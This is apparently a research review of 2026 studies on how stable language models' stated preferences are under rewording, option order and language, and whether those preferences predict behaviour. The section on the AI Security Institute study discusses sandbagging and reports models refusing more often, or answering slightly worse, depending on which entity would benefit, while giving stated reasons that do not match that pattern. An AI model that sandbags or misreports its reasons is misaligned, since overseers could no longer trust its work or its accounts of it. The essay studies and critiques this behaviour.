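The effects are measured with different statistics, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the spread within each row is informative. Asking for reasons hardly changed the ratings when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy, but changed them a great deal when the letters differed in their attitude to the future. A single figure for the stability of a model's preferences would not show this difference.

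The prompt for the last row asks for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating, but its template puts the rating first. If the models followed the template, they gave the rating before writing any reasoning, so the request for a justification was enough to change the rating.

The paper's evidence on the other two assumptions is less relevant to stability. Grouping countries by only one or two cultural dimensions recovered the full grouping little better than chance, but this was also true of the human survey data. When the researchers told models to answer as a typical person from a country, the answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human data as countries were from each other. With optimised prompts, they were 1.94 times as far. But the human data are national aggregates, while a model gives one answer to each question. A real citizen's answers would probably also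 be further from the national figures than those figures are from each other.

### When a rewording adds something

The prompts differ in more than the job title, although Khan and colleagues describe the change of role as trivial. Only the hiring manager's prompt includes the phrase "an organization focused on improvement and progress". That is a reason to favour a forward-looking letter, and the role had its largest effect on that dimension. Some of the effect may therefore be a sensible response to new information.

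A logically equivalent rewording should avoid this difficulty. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) worded the same life-or-death vote in two ways. Anyone who votes A survives, while B voters survive if B wins and die if it loses. The first wording begins by guaranteeing that A voters survive, then adds that B voters die if fewer than half choose B. The second says that B voters die if more than half choose A, and that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The two differ only in an exact tie, which the second wording leaves open.

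Wang and Zhang tested 82 models from 11 families on both wordings, 20 times each, and classified the 3,280 replies as A, B or non-compliant. The share of B replies rose from 4.3 per cent with the first wording to 68.8 per cent with the second.

| Model family | Models tested | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85.0% |
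| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71.4% |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

These percentages include refusals and unclear replies in the total, which understates the reversal in some families. Every Claude reply that named an option named A under the first wording (210 replies) and B under the second (200). Across all the models, 98 replies to the first wording and 166 to the second were refusals or unclear, too few to explain the reversal. Even if all 98 were counted as B and none of the 166 were, the share of B would still rise from 10.2 to 68.8 per cent.

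The answers changed with the wording, but it is less clear that a preference changed, because the best vote depends partly on what other people will do. If everyone reads the same version, readers of the first may expect most people to take the guaranteed option, which makes B dangerous and unlikely to save anybody. Readers of the second may expect most people to choose B, in which case voting B carries little risk and helps protect the other B voters. Someone with fixed values who wants to survive and wants others to survive could reasonably vote A in the first case and B in the second. A choice whose outcome doesn't depend on other voters would be a better test of whether wording alone changes what a model prefers.

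The design has other limits, some of which Wang and Zhang acknowledge. Each version has only one wording, so we can't tell whether the opening guarantee, the phrase "everyone will survive" or something else made the difference. The cautious option is always A. A habit of answering A can't explain the shift, because the letters are the same in both versions, but the percentages might change if the letters were swapped. The sampling temperature was 0.1, at which a model mostly repeats itself, so the number of independent observations per version is closer to 82 than to 1,640. The comparison between model families is observational, so it can't show why DeepSeek's models moved so little. With three models and a rise from 15 votes for B to 21, the difference could easily be chance.

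Wang and Zhang also compared replies that came with visible reasoning with those that didn't. Under the second wording, models chose B in 25.4 per cent of replies with reasoning and 81.1 per cent of those without. Under the first, the figures were 0.3 and 5.4 per cent. Reasoning may help a model notice that A is safe either way. But Wang and Zhang didn't switch reasoning on and off in the same models, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

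### Order, labels and framing in choices about money

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to varying how far apart the options are in value, which nobody did with the letters or the vote. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts also set a time horizon, from one month to fifty years, and told the model to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within it. Only the $20,000 arrives within a horizon of one, two or five years.

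Each model answered 960 prompts, made by combining ten horizon settings (including no horizon), three sums, eight framings, two sets of labels and both orders of the options. *Order stability* is the share of matched prompts in which the model chose the same sum after the options swapped places. A model that chose at random would score about 50 per cent. A model that always took the first option would score zero, so a very low score indicates that the model consistently chose by position rather than at random.

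| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 31% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 6% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 65% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 83% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

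The first column shows a small open model from Alibaba, whose activations the researchers later studied. They chose it partly because its preferences seemed stable under small changes to the prompt. They are stable when the prompt sets no time horizon, and at horizons of six months and ten years. At the horizons in between, the model takes whichever sum the prompt lists first. With both orders combined, it chose the sum paid later in 47 to 53 per cent of these prompts, which looks like indecision unless the results are split by order.

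Option order also affects models that look mildly patient. In prompts with no horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 62 per cent of the time. It chose that sum every time it was listed second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 96 and 92 per cent of the time in the two orders, which is much stronger evidence of a preference for waiting.

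A model can answer consistently and still choose badly. At five years, the older Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in both orders in 83 per cent of cases, but it chose the sum that would arrive too late in 92 per cent of prompts. The larger commercial models mostly chose the sum that would arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that the Claude models do this by a crude rule, taking the sooner sum for anything under ten years, rather than by reasoning about when the money arrives. The evidence for Opus 4.7 doesn't support this, because the later sum arrives at ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point.

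Changing the labels mattered less than changing the order. When the horizon matched one of the two payment dates, most models gave the same answer whether the options were labeled a and b or x and y. Agreement was lower for several model families at horizons of one to five years. The labels had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so its reversals come from the order of the options rather than their labels.

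The framings, which presented the choice as, for instance, a household's, an individual's or a committee's, shifted some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. One framing stresses long-term thinking, and a model that becomes more patient after reading it is arguably following the prompt. Without a breakdown by framing, a low score for context stability could mean either that a model answers erratically or that it is following the prompt.

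In another experiment, Qwen3-4B appeared much more patient than people under one method of measurement and slightly less patient under another. Psychologists often estimate impatience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They then fit a rate k, so that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. The model had a k of 0.0025, against about 0.013 for people in a comparison group, so $100 in 30 days is worth $93 now to the model and $72 to a person. The researchers then asked the same 27 questions but adjusted the later sum until the model switched its answer. The median k became 0.018, which makes the same $100 worth about $65.

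The model did worse when asked to reason before answering, with a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, reasoning that the money might meet immediate needs.

### Whether the internal signal is steadier than the answers

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents time more finely than its choices suggest. Its activations form ordered clusters for time horizons from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens between the user's turn and the model's, these clusters give way to two groups, one of prompts where the model will choose the sooner sum and one of prompts where it will choose the later sum. The groups overlap heavily at the marker that closes the user's turn but are clearly separate by the last token before the reply.

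The researchers trained linear probes on 300 pairs of answers to questions such as what an organisation should focus on. One answer in each pair had a short-term outlook ("Firefighting and troubleshooting") and the other a long-term one ("Culture-building and capability development"), but neither used any words for time. At layer 26 of 36, the probe classified 99.2 per cent of held-out answers correctly (119 of 120). Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

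As with the utility probes of Mazeika and colleagues, high accuracy doesn't establish a preference. This probe learned to predict the outlook of the text, not which answer the model preferred. Its accuracy was already about 80 per cent at the first layer, before most of the model's processing, so much of the information is probably in the words themselves. The probe's steadiness is therefore not evidence that the model has a steady preference.

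The experiments that intervene on activations test more directly what affects the choice. The researchers copied the activations of single components from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer moved. They did this for 71 pairs of prompts, selected partly because the model's answers to the two already differed clearly. The components with the largest effects were in layers 21, 24, 31 and 35. Based on these results, the probes and two gradient-based methods, the researchers placed temporal preference in layers 17 to 35. That range is about half of the model, and it is not specific to choices about time, because a different probe detected information in many of the same layers about whether a chain of arithmetic contains an error.

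They also steered the model, using the weights of the layer 26 probe as the direction. Adding it at layer 22 worked best, multiplying the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. For a typical test question, that raises the probability of that answer from about 54 to 80 per cent. In open-ended replies, steering one way moved the model's advice towards resilience and redesign, and steering the other way moved it towards urgent first steps. Adding the direction at layer 26 had much less effect, and stronger steering produced incoherent text.

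This is fairly good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about time, but weaker evidence that it represents a preference. The baseline for the 3.4 figure is the unsteered model, not a random push of equal size, and the researchers acknowledge that the direction may include features that merely correlate with outlook. Pushing a model towards strategic vocabulary could make a strategic answer more likely without making the model more patient.

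None of this shows a stable preference beneath the unstable answers. At a horizon of two years, reversing the order of the options reverses the model's choice, so any internal signal that predicts that choice must also reverse. Information about the horizon in the prompt and the outlook of each option could stay the same. To find a stable preference that doesn't appear in the answers, researchers would need a signal that indicates a preference for the same sum in both orders, even when the model's answer depends on position.

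### Values expressed in different languages

Changing the language produces smaller shifts in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations on subjective matters, divided about equally between three Claude models and 20 languages. It examines values expressed in Claude's replies, such as encouragement or accuracy, rather than stated preferences between options. The researchers grouped values that tend to occur together and placed each conversation on four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian.

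The differences between models were small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If positions follow bell curves of equal spread, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet conversation about 61 per cent of the time.

Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but people writing in Hindi may still ask for different things from people writing in Russian. A model assigned the value labels. The AI news site The Decoder identifies it as Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, and reports that Anthropic's checks couldn't fully rule out a language bias in the labelling. If Sonnet rates equally polite text as warmer in Arabic than in English, for example, part of the difference between the languages would come from the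 labelling. The four axes also capture only about 15 per cent of the variation that remained after the controls.

### Close options and fair tests of stability

A model can have stable preferences between very different options and unstable ones between similar options, even if position affects it equally in both cases. The earlier formula with a bonus β for the first option shows how. With β fixed at 1, changing only the utility gap gives these results:

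| Utility gap in favour of X | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 29% | 37% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 92% | 92% |

For the same model, 92 per cent of choices survive a change of order when only pairs three units apart are tested, but 37 per cent do when only close pairs are tested. This helps to reconcile the reversals described here with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found across wordings, since their 500 outcomes ranged widely, from a new kayak to a global catastrophe.

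It also fits the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model reliably takes the sooner sum when the horizon is six months and the later one when it is ten years, so at some horizon in between it must value the two equally, and there their position in the prompt can decide the answer. The options are close for the model, perhaps because it gives some weight to the horizon and some to the much larger sum, even though only one of them pays in time under the terms of the prompt.

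This explanation risks being circular, because a researcher could attribute any reversal to near-indifference after the fact. To avoid that, the researcher can estimate the gap from other comparisons, predict how often the choice should survive a swap, and test the prediction. If a scale puts X three units above Y and the model still reverses its choice half the time, the preference is unstable, and near-indifference does not explain the reversals. The formula also assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair, whereas a model might rely on position more for confusing questions.

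The options being close doesn't obviously explain the models' votes. Mistral's models never chose B under one wording and always chose it under the other, so the wording overrode any fixed preference they may have had between the options.

A fair test therefore has to report agreement separately for close and distant pairs, and give the rate for each order or wording as well as the average. It also needs a baseline showing how often answers agree when the identical question is repeated, since some answers change anyway. It should report refusals and neutral answers separately, and include the full prompts so that readers can judge whether the new version is still the same question. For a claim such as the one about nationalities, the test should cover the comparison at issue.

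## Whether stated preferences predict what models do

A model's stated preference can stay the same when questions are reworded or reordered, yet affect nothing except its answers to other questions about preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used five frontier models' answers to rank 72 entities, then checked whether each model's ranking predicted its advice, its refusals and the quality of its work. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences influence its work. The study tests for that influence, but they note in a revised abstract that they don't measure sandbagging itself.

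The paper calls the models A to E and describes the entities only as ones a user might donate money to. Readers therefore can't check whether the entities differ in some other way that would explain the results, such as how controversial they are.

### Two rankings of the same entities

The researchers first asked each model which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world". They asked about all 2,556 pairs five times each, reversing the order in two of the five. They then scored each entity with a formula from chess:

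score = 1500 + 32 × (actual wins − expected wins)

Every entity starts at 1500, so its expected win rate is one half. The score is therefore a count of wins on a different scale. For example, an entity that beats 50 of its 71 opponents scores 1500 + 32 × (50 − 35.5) = 1964.

For the second ranking, the models ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply, from best to least good for the world. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. As a control, the researchers had the models sort the same entities alphabetically. Alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the preference rankings (0.06 to 0.09), so the models weren't just alphabetising. The control doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as ranking famous entities higher.

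The rankings from both questions measure the model's judgements of impact rather than its preferences. Someone can believe that a malaria charity does more good than their local football club and still care more about the club. This difference affects what the rest of the study can show.

### Advice and refusals

In the advice test, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

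No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, as Slama and colleagues stress, but the second prompt asked for "more donated to more useful" entities, which is close to asking for the impact ranking again. The first prompt is also close to that, since a sensible adviser would recommend whichever entity does more good. The result is probably better evidence that the ranking is stable under rewording than that a preference guides behaviour. It still matters to users, who may donate according to a ranking they didn't ask to see.

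More surprisingly, all five models refused to choose more often when a donation question included entities they ranked lower. The researchers repeated each question until the model chose, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. When an entity was paired with an average one, ranking it one standard deviation lower added about 0.3 to 0.4 attempts for Model A and 16 to 20 for Model D.

The models did not mention this in their reasons for refusing. Model B cited neutrality in 92 per cent of its refusals, yet a neutral model should refuse equally often whichever entities the user names. Training may have taught the models to avoid controversial comparisons. If controversial entities also rank lower, the refusals would follow the ranking without being caused by it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation.

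### Accuracy on short questions and longer tasks

The researchers tested performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user tells the model that a correct answer will win $1,000, which the user will donate to a named entity. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities. In the table, a positive correlation means the model gave better answers or refused less often for entities it ranked higher.

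| Model | Donation advice | Donation refusals | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Did not refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Did not refuse |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The substantial accuracy correlations for models B and C measure how consistently accuracy rises with an entity's rank, not how much it rises. Model C answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for the entities it ranked lowest and 89.5 per cent for those it ranked highest, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. Each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of answers, so even a tiny difference can produce a consistent order. A second set of 3,270 questions gave the same patterns, including the reversed one in Model D. On that set, models B and C also did better when the prompt named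 any entity than when it named none, and naming an entity may have mattered more than which one was named.

Model D's refusals are hard to reconcile with a single preference that drives behaviour. It refused donation advice more often for entities it ranked low, but refused BoolQ questions more often for entities it ranked high. Model C was more consistent, refusing more often for low-ranked entities on both tasks. It also told those users more often that helping would be cheating, although the requests differed only in the name.

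The researchers also gave the models tools and longer tasks: 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 computer security puzzles from Cybench. They compared only each model's five highest and five lowest entities, and found no significant difference for any model. Each model made 1,325 GAIA attempts and 400 Cybench attempts for each group of entities. If the attempts are independent and 80 per cent succeed, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 percentage points on GAIA and 5 on Cybench, so these tests would miss a difference as small as Model C's on BoolQ.

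### Why advice might follow preferences when performance doesn't

The simplest explanation is that a model has to compare two entities to recommend one for a donation, but the answer to a BoolQ question is in the passage, and information about the beneficiary doesn't help the model find it.

Slama and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Developers train models heavily to be helpful, and that training may outweigh any preference when a user says the answer is important. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text about which entities people admire, which needn't affect how hard a model works. The difference matters for safety because a preference suppressed by helpfulness training could reappear where that training has less influence. The researchers think learned associations are the more likely explanation for their results. That seems right, since the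 question they used to measure preferences elicits this kind of association.

Another possibility is that one-word answers leave a model no room to try harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with open-ended writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's utilities. A panel of three other models then compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6.

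The same models could write better when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, an addition that produced the winning entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Length may explain some of this, since the addition made incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. The promised outcome could matter too, as entries written for a sponsor with a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

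This is a stronger null result than the one on BoolQ, because the researchers showed that their test could detect a change in quality. But in three of the four sets of outcomes, both alternatives saved lives. A model that ranks one nationality above another might still have no reason to write a worse essay when the prize saves people from the lower-ranked one. A model also has no reason to try harder if it doesn't believe the sponsor is real, and a commenter in the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* noted that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task while keeping it realistic.

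Games avoid part of this problem because the choice determines the payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict choices in the final round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the models' choices most consistently on how much money a model kept for itself. The size of the errors on the partner's payoff and on environmental outcomes varied by game and model. So preferences fitted to answers can also fail to predict choices that involve no effort.

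### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* reports a much larger mismatch than the one on BoolQ, but between two kinds of answer. Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and reworded each ten times. The share of replies that endorse a principle gives its general probability. They then put the model in concrete scenarios and counted how often its choices fitted the same principle. The simplest measure of the shift is

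D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

The average shift between a model's answers to general questions and its choices in concrete scenarios was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A shift of 0.37 could mean that a model endorses a principle in 90 per cent of general questions but follows it in only 53 per cent of scenarios. GPT-4.1 shifted most on questions about reciprocity (0.617) and least on fairness (0.203). The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84 per cent of the general questions, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios.

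Absolute differences can't be negative, so random variation alone makes the average positive. If a model followed a principle half the time in both settings, the rates in two samples of ten replies each would still differ by about 0.18 on average. The reported shifts are about twice that.

The paper's second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is less reliable. It measures how badly the general probabilities predict the choices in context, and averages 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculate both measures from the same replies, so neither directly measures what happens inside the model. The paper also reports an absolute shift of 0.312 and a divergence of zero for Gemini on one question about risk. A divergence of zero means the probabilities didn't change, so at least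 one of these values must be wrong.

Many of the scenarios also change the question. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it steered a car into one person to save five. It refused to steer into two people to save five, which the researchers count as a deviation, but someone can accept sacrificing one person for five without accepting sacrificing two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model is told that it is Peter and has to say whom he likes, so it makes a choice in character instead of stating a factual belief about people.

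The comparison between Peter and Kate is more convincing, because the two prompts differ only in names and genders. GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner with a lower income when answering as Peter, and an average-looking partner with a higher income when answering as Kate. When the researchers asked why, it gave compatibility as the reason and never mentioned gender.

### When models report their own weights

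By contrast, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models' reports about their choices were fairly accurate. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, by giving each of five attributes a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always takes the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −50, and ignore the other three attributes. With both attributes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a flat with ceiling height 0.9 and floor area 0.8 scores 72 − 40 = 32. A flat with ceiling height 0.5 and floor area 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so he picks that one, even though its ceiling is lower.

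The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The earlier choices weren't in these conversations, so the models couldn't work out the answer from them. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from choices.

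| Reports compared with choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The practice used examples of correct reports for half of the characters, and the test used the other half. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

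The first two rows are good evidence that a model can report something it learned only from examples. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' guesses were almost useless. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe themselves accurately as a side effect.

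The evidence about untrained preferences is weaker. For these, the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on what they already assumed about each character. The models could have used common sense for both the choices and the reports, and the comparison with the original model can't rule that out. A better control would be to have a different model guess the weights from the character and the attributes alone. If its guesses were as accurate, the reports could be explained without special access to the first model's workings. The improvement with practice is harder to attribute to common sense, since the practice examples used random weights, but some of it could come from learning to use the reporting scale.

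These preferences also belong to characters, and every choice is hypothetical. The experiment shows that a model's account of its choices can match the choices it makes when asked. It doesn't test whether the Assistant's own preferences affect how it does its work.

### What behaviour can't settle

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that when a stated preference fails to predict behaviour, the researcher may have asked about the wrong thing. Earlier studies often compared models' behaviour with broad personality traits, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues compare trait questions with questions about the intention to do one particular thing, which predict human behaviour much better. By that standard, asking a model which entity does most good is a poor way to predict its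 accuracy on BoolQ. It would be more relevant to ask whether the model would work less carefully for one user's cause than for another's.

Even with a better question, a model's reports might not match its actions, because different processes in the model could produce them. Separate processes could also produce reports and actions that match. For example, a model could say that it works equally hard for everyone because training taught it to say so, and work equally hard because training separately taught it to be helpful. Its reports would then be accurate, but changing whatever produces them would leave its work unchanged. To find out whether reports and actions share a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect on both, as one experiment on risk-taking does.

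## A direction for task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

To find what produces Gemma-3-27B's choices, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how strongly the model favours each of several thousand tasks. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*. When they add this vector to the activations for one task and subtract it from those for another, Gemma almost always picks the task they added it to. It is harder to say what the vector encodes, because the tasks Gemma likes are often also the ones it treats as acceptable and the ones it is about to do.

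These results are for the Assistant persona, although the vector also affects choices under other personas. To study the Assistant, the researchers gave Gemma no instructions about who it was. As a check, they told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant and measured the utilities of 200 tasks again. The two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975.

### From choices to a probe

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public datasets. The tasks are requests that people sent to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition maths problems, harmful requests, and prompts that press a model to do something ethically questionable. Each choice prompt contained two tasks in random order. According to an earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the prompt told Gemma to choose one task, name it at the start of the reply and then complete it. Gemma therefore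 had to act on its choices, whereas the choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected were hypothetical. Both studies used the same method to fit utilities to the choices.

In the post, each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, and utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Gemma strongly favoured maths and fiction, and strongly avoided harmful requests.

The probe is trained on activations from a different prompt, in which Gemma reads a single task with no mention of a choice. The researchers record these activations, h, at the marker that closes the user's turn. Because Gemma sees only one task, the probe must rely on information already present when a user simply gives Gemma that task, not on which of two tasks Gemma is about to choose.

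The researchers trained the probe by *ridge regression*, which looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ (w·h + b − μ)² + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training tasks and measures how far the predictions are from the utilities μ. The last term penalises large weights, to stop the probe from fitting only its training tasks. Varying the penalty's strength, α, from 1,000 to about 21,500 made little difference, and the correlation on tasks set aside for tuning stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

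Gemma has 62 layers, and the researchers trained probes at 20 of them. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose gradually to a plateau between layers 26 and 35. The correlation at layer 2 suggests that much of a task's utility can be predicted from the kind of task it is, before the model has done much processing.

### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A *descriptive representation* encodes what something is, for example that a prompt is a maths problem. An *evaluative representation* encodes how favourable it is to the model in the current context. The post defines evaluative representations as internal states that encode, roughly, "how much do i want this?" and that help drive choices. It uses an animal to show how easily the two can be confused. The animal might represent that an action leads to food. This representation would be descriptive because it encodes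 a fact about the action, even though it would correlate closely with what the animal wants.

Gemma's preference for maths creates the same problem, since a probe that detects maths will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore use three tests. The probe should predict preferences on topics absent from its training data. Its scores should change when the context changes Gemma's preferences but the task stays the same. Pushing the activations along the vector should change Gemma's choices.

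They also care about the distinction because of AI welfare. Several theories hold that a being's interests can count morally only if it has evaluative states that drive its choices, though none treats such states as sufficient.

### Predicting preferences on new topics

| Correlation of probe scores with utilities | New tasks, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
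| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The Gemma probe accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation in utilities on familiar topics and slightly less, about 70 per cent, on new ones. In the post, a similar probe picked the task with the higher chance of being chosen in 77 per cent of pairs. Using the fitted utilities directly would have given the right answer in only about 87 per cent, because they summarise noisy choices.

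The test on new topics depends on topic labels that a language model assigned. Labels from two such models agreed on 88.2 per cent of the tasks that could be compared, so some tasks on a topic meant to be left out may have stayed in the training set. That would help any probe, so it matters less for comparisons between probes.

One such comparison uses a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B to predict the same utilities. This probe did worse than the probes on Gemma's and Qwen's activations, and the gap was wider on new topics. This suggests that the chat models' activations contain information that helps predict choices and is missing from a good general description of the task.

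The size of the gap depends heavily on the encoder. The post first used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached 0.35 on new topics against 0.82 for Gemma. A commenter objected that such a small model made the comparison unfair. The author agreed and tried the much larger Qwen encoder, which scored close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on pre-trained Gemma (the model before its training as an assistant). So roughly half of the original gap came from using a weak encoder, and an even better encoder might close more of it.

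The result for pre-trained Gemma is puzzling because a model that only continues text is unlikely to have preferences between tasks. The post offers two explanations. Pre-training may teach a model to represent the values of the character it is writing as, and the Assistant may then reuse those representations. Or pre-trained Gemma may have learned complicated descriptive features that happen to correlate with the Assistant's preferences. If so, success on new topics can't show that a representation is evaluative.

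Assistant training improved predictions most on safety topics, maths and coding, the areas where developers train models hardest. But the author concedes that this training might only have taught Gemma to gather information about the task at the end of the user's turn, where the probe reads activations. As a better comparison, a commenter proposed training one probe on a model's own activations and another on a second model's activations, then seeing which better predicts the first model's choices. If Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's choices best, and the other model's activations predicted its own choices best, a difference in how well the two models represent tasks in general couldn't explain both results.

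### Changing the preference while the task stays the same

In the second test, a prompt tells Gemma what it likes or dislikes. For example, one prompt says "You adore cheese" and another says "You hate cheese", and Gemma sees the same cheese-related tasks after each. The researchers wrote 16 such prompts, one positive and one negative for each of eight topics, and used six tasks per topic. For each task, they measured how much the prompt changed how often Gemma chose the task, and how much it changed the probe's score, compared with no prompt. The two changes had a correlation of 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's topic and 0.65 across all tasks.

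The correlation of 0.95 shows that the score moves in the right direction, but it doesn't show that a larger change in preference produces a larger change in score. Positive prompts should raise both choice and score, and negative prompts should lower both, so the points form two groups far apart. Even if the changes in choice and score were unrelated within each group, the overall correlation would still be 0.95 if the points scattered by about 23 per cent of the group's distance from the middle.

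A second analysis gives stronger evidence that the probe detects more than the content of a task. The researchers fitted new utilities under each prompt, which barely correlated with the default ones (0.11). When the original probe was applied to activations recorded under the new prompts, its predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63. A probe that detected only task content would have kept giving roughly the default scores, and so would have done little better than 0.11.

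The next version separates the subject of a task from its type. The prompt says that Gemma hates cheese and then gives it a maths problem about cheese, which combines a subject it has been told to dislike with a type of task it usually prefers. Other prompts state both attitudes, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, or the reverse. Gilg and colleagues report that changes in score correlated with changes in choice at 0.86 when the prompt mentioned only the subject, and at 0.88 across 48 conditions with opposing attitudes.

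They argue that the probe can't simply be measuring obedience to the prompt, since the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh cheese against maths. That is a fair point, but a simpler explanation is that the direction could add up how well each part of a task fits the attitudes in the prompt, and Gemma could use the same sum to choose. Whether that sum is the model's own resolution of a conflict, as they call it, depends partly on how one defines the phrase.

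The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. One version ends "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", while in the other the character finds them painfully dull. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much higher the probe scored them under the enthusiastic version. On Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons. On Qwen it came first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same maths problem. A random ranking would put the matching task first less than once in 40 comparisons. According to the post, the matching task came second in Gemma's four misses, behind a similar task.

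Both versions mention the same topic, so a direction that encoded only whether a task had come up earlier in the prompt would give similar scores under both. The probe must be sensitive to the attitude as well as the topic.

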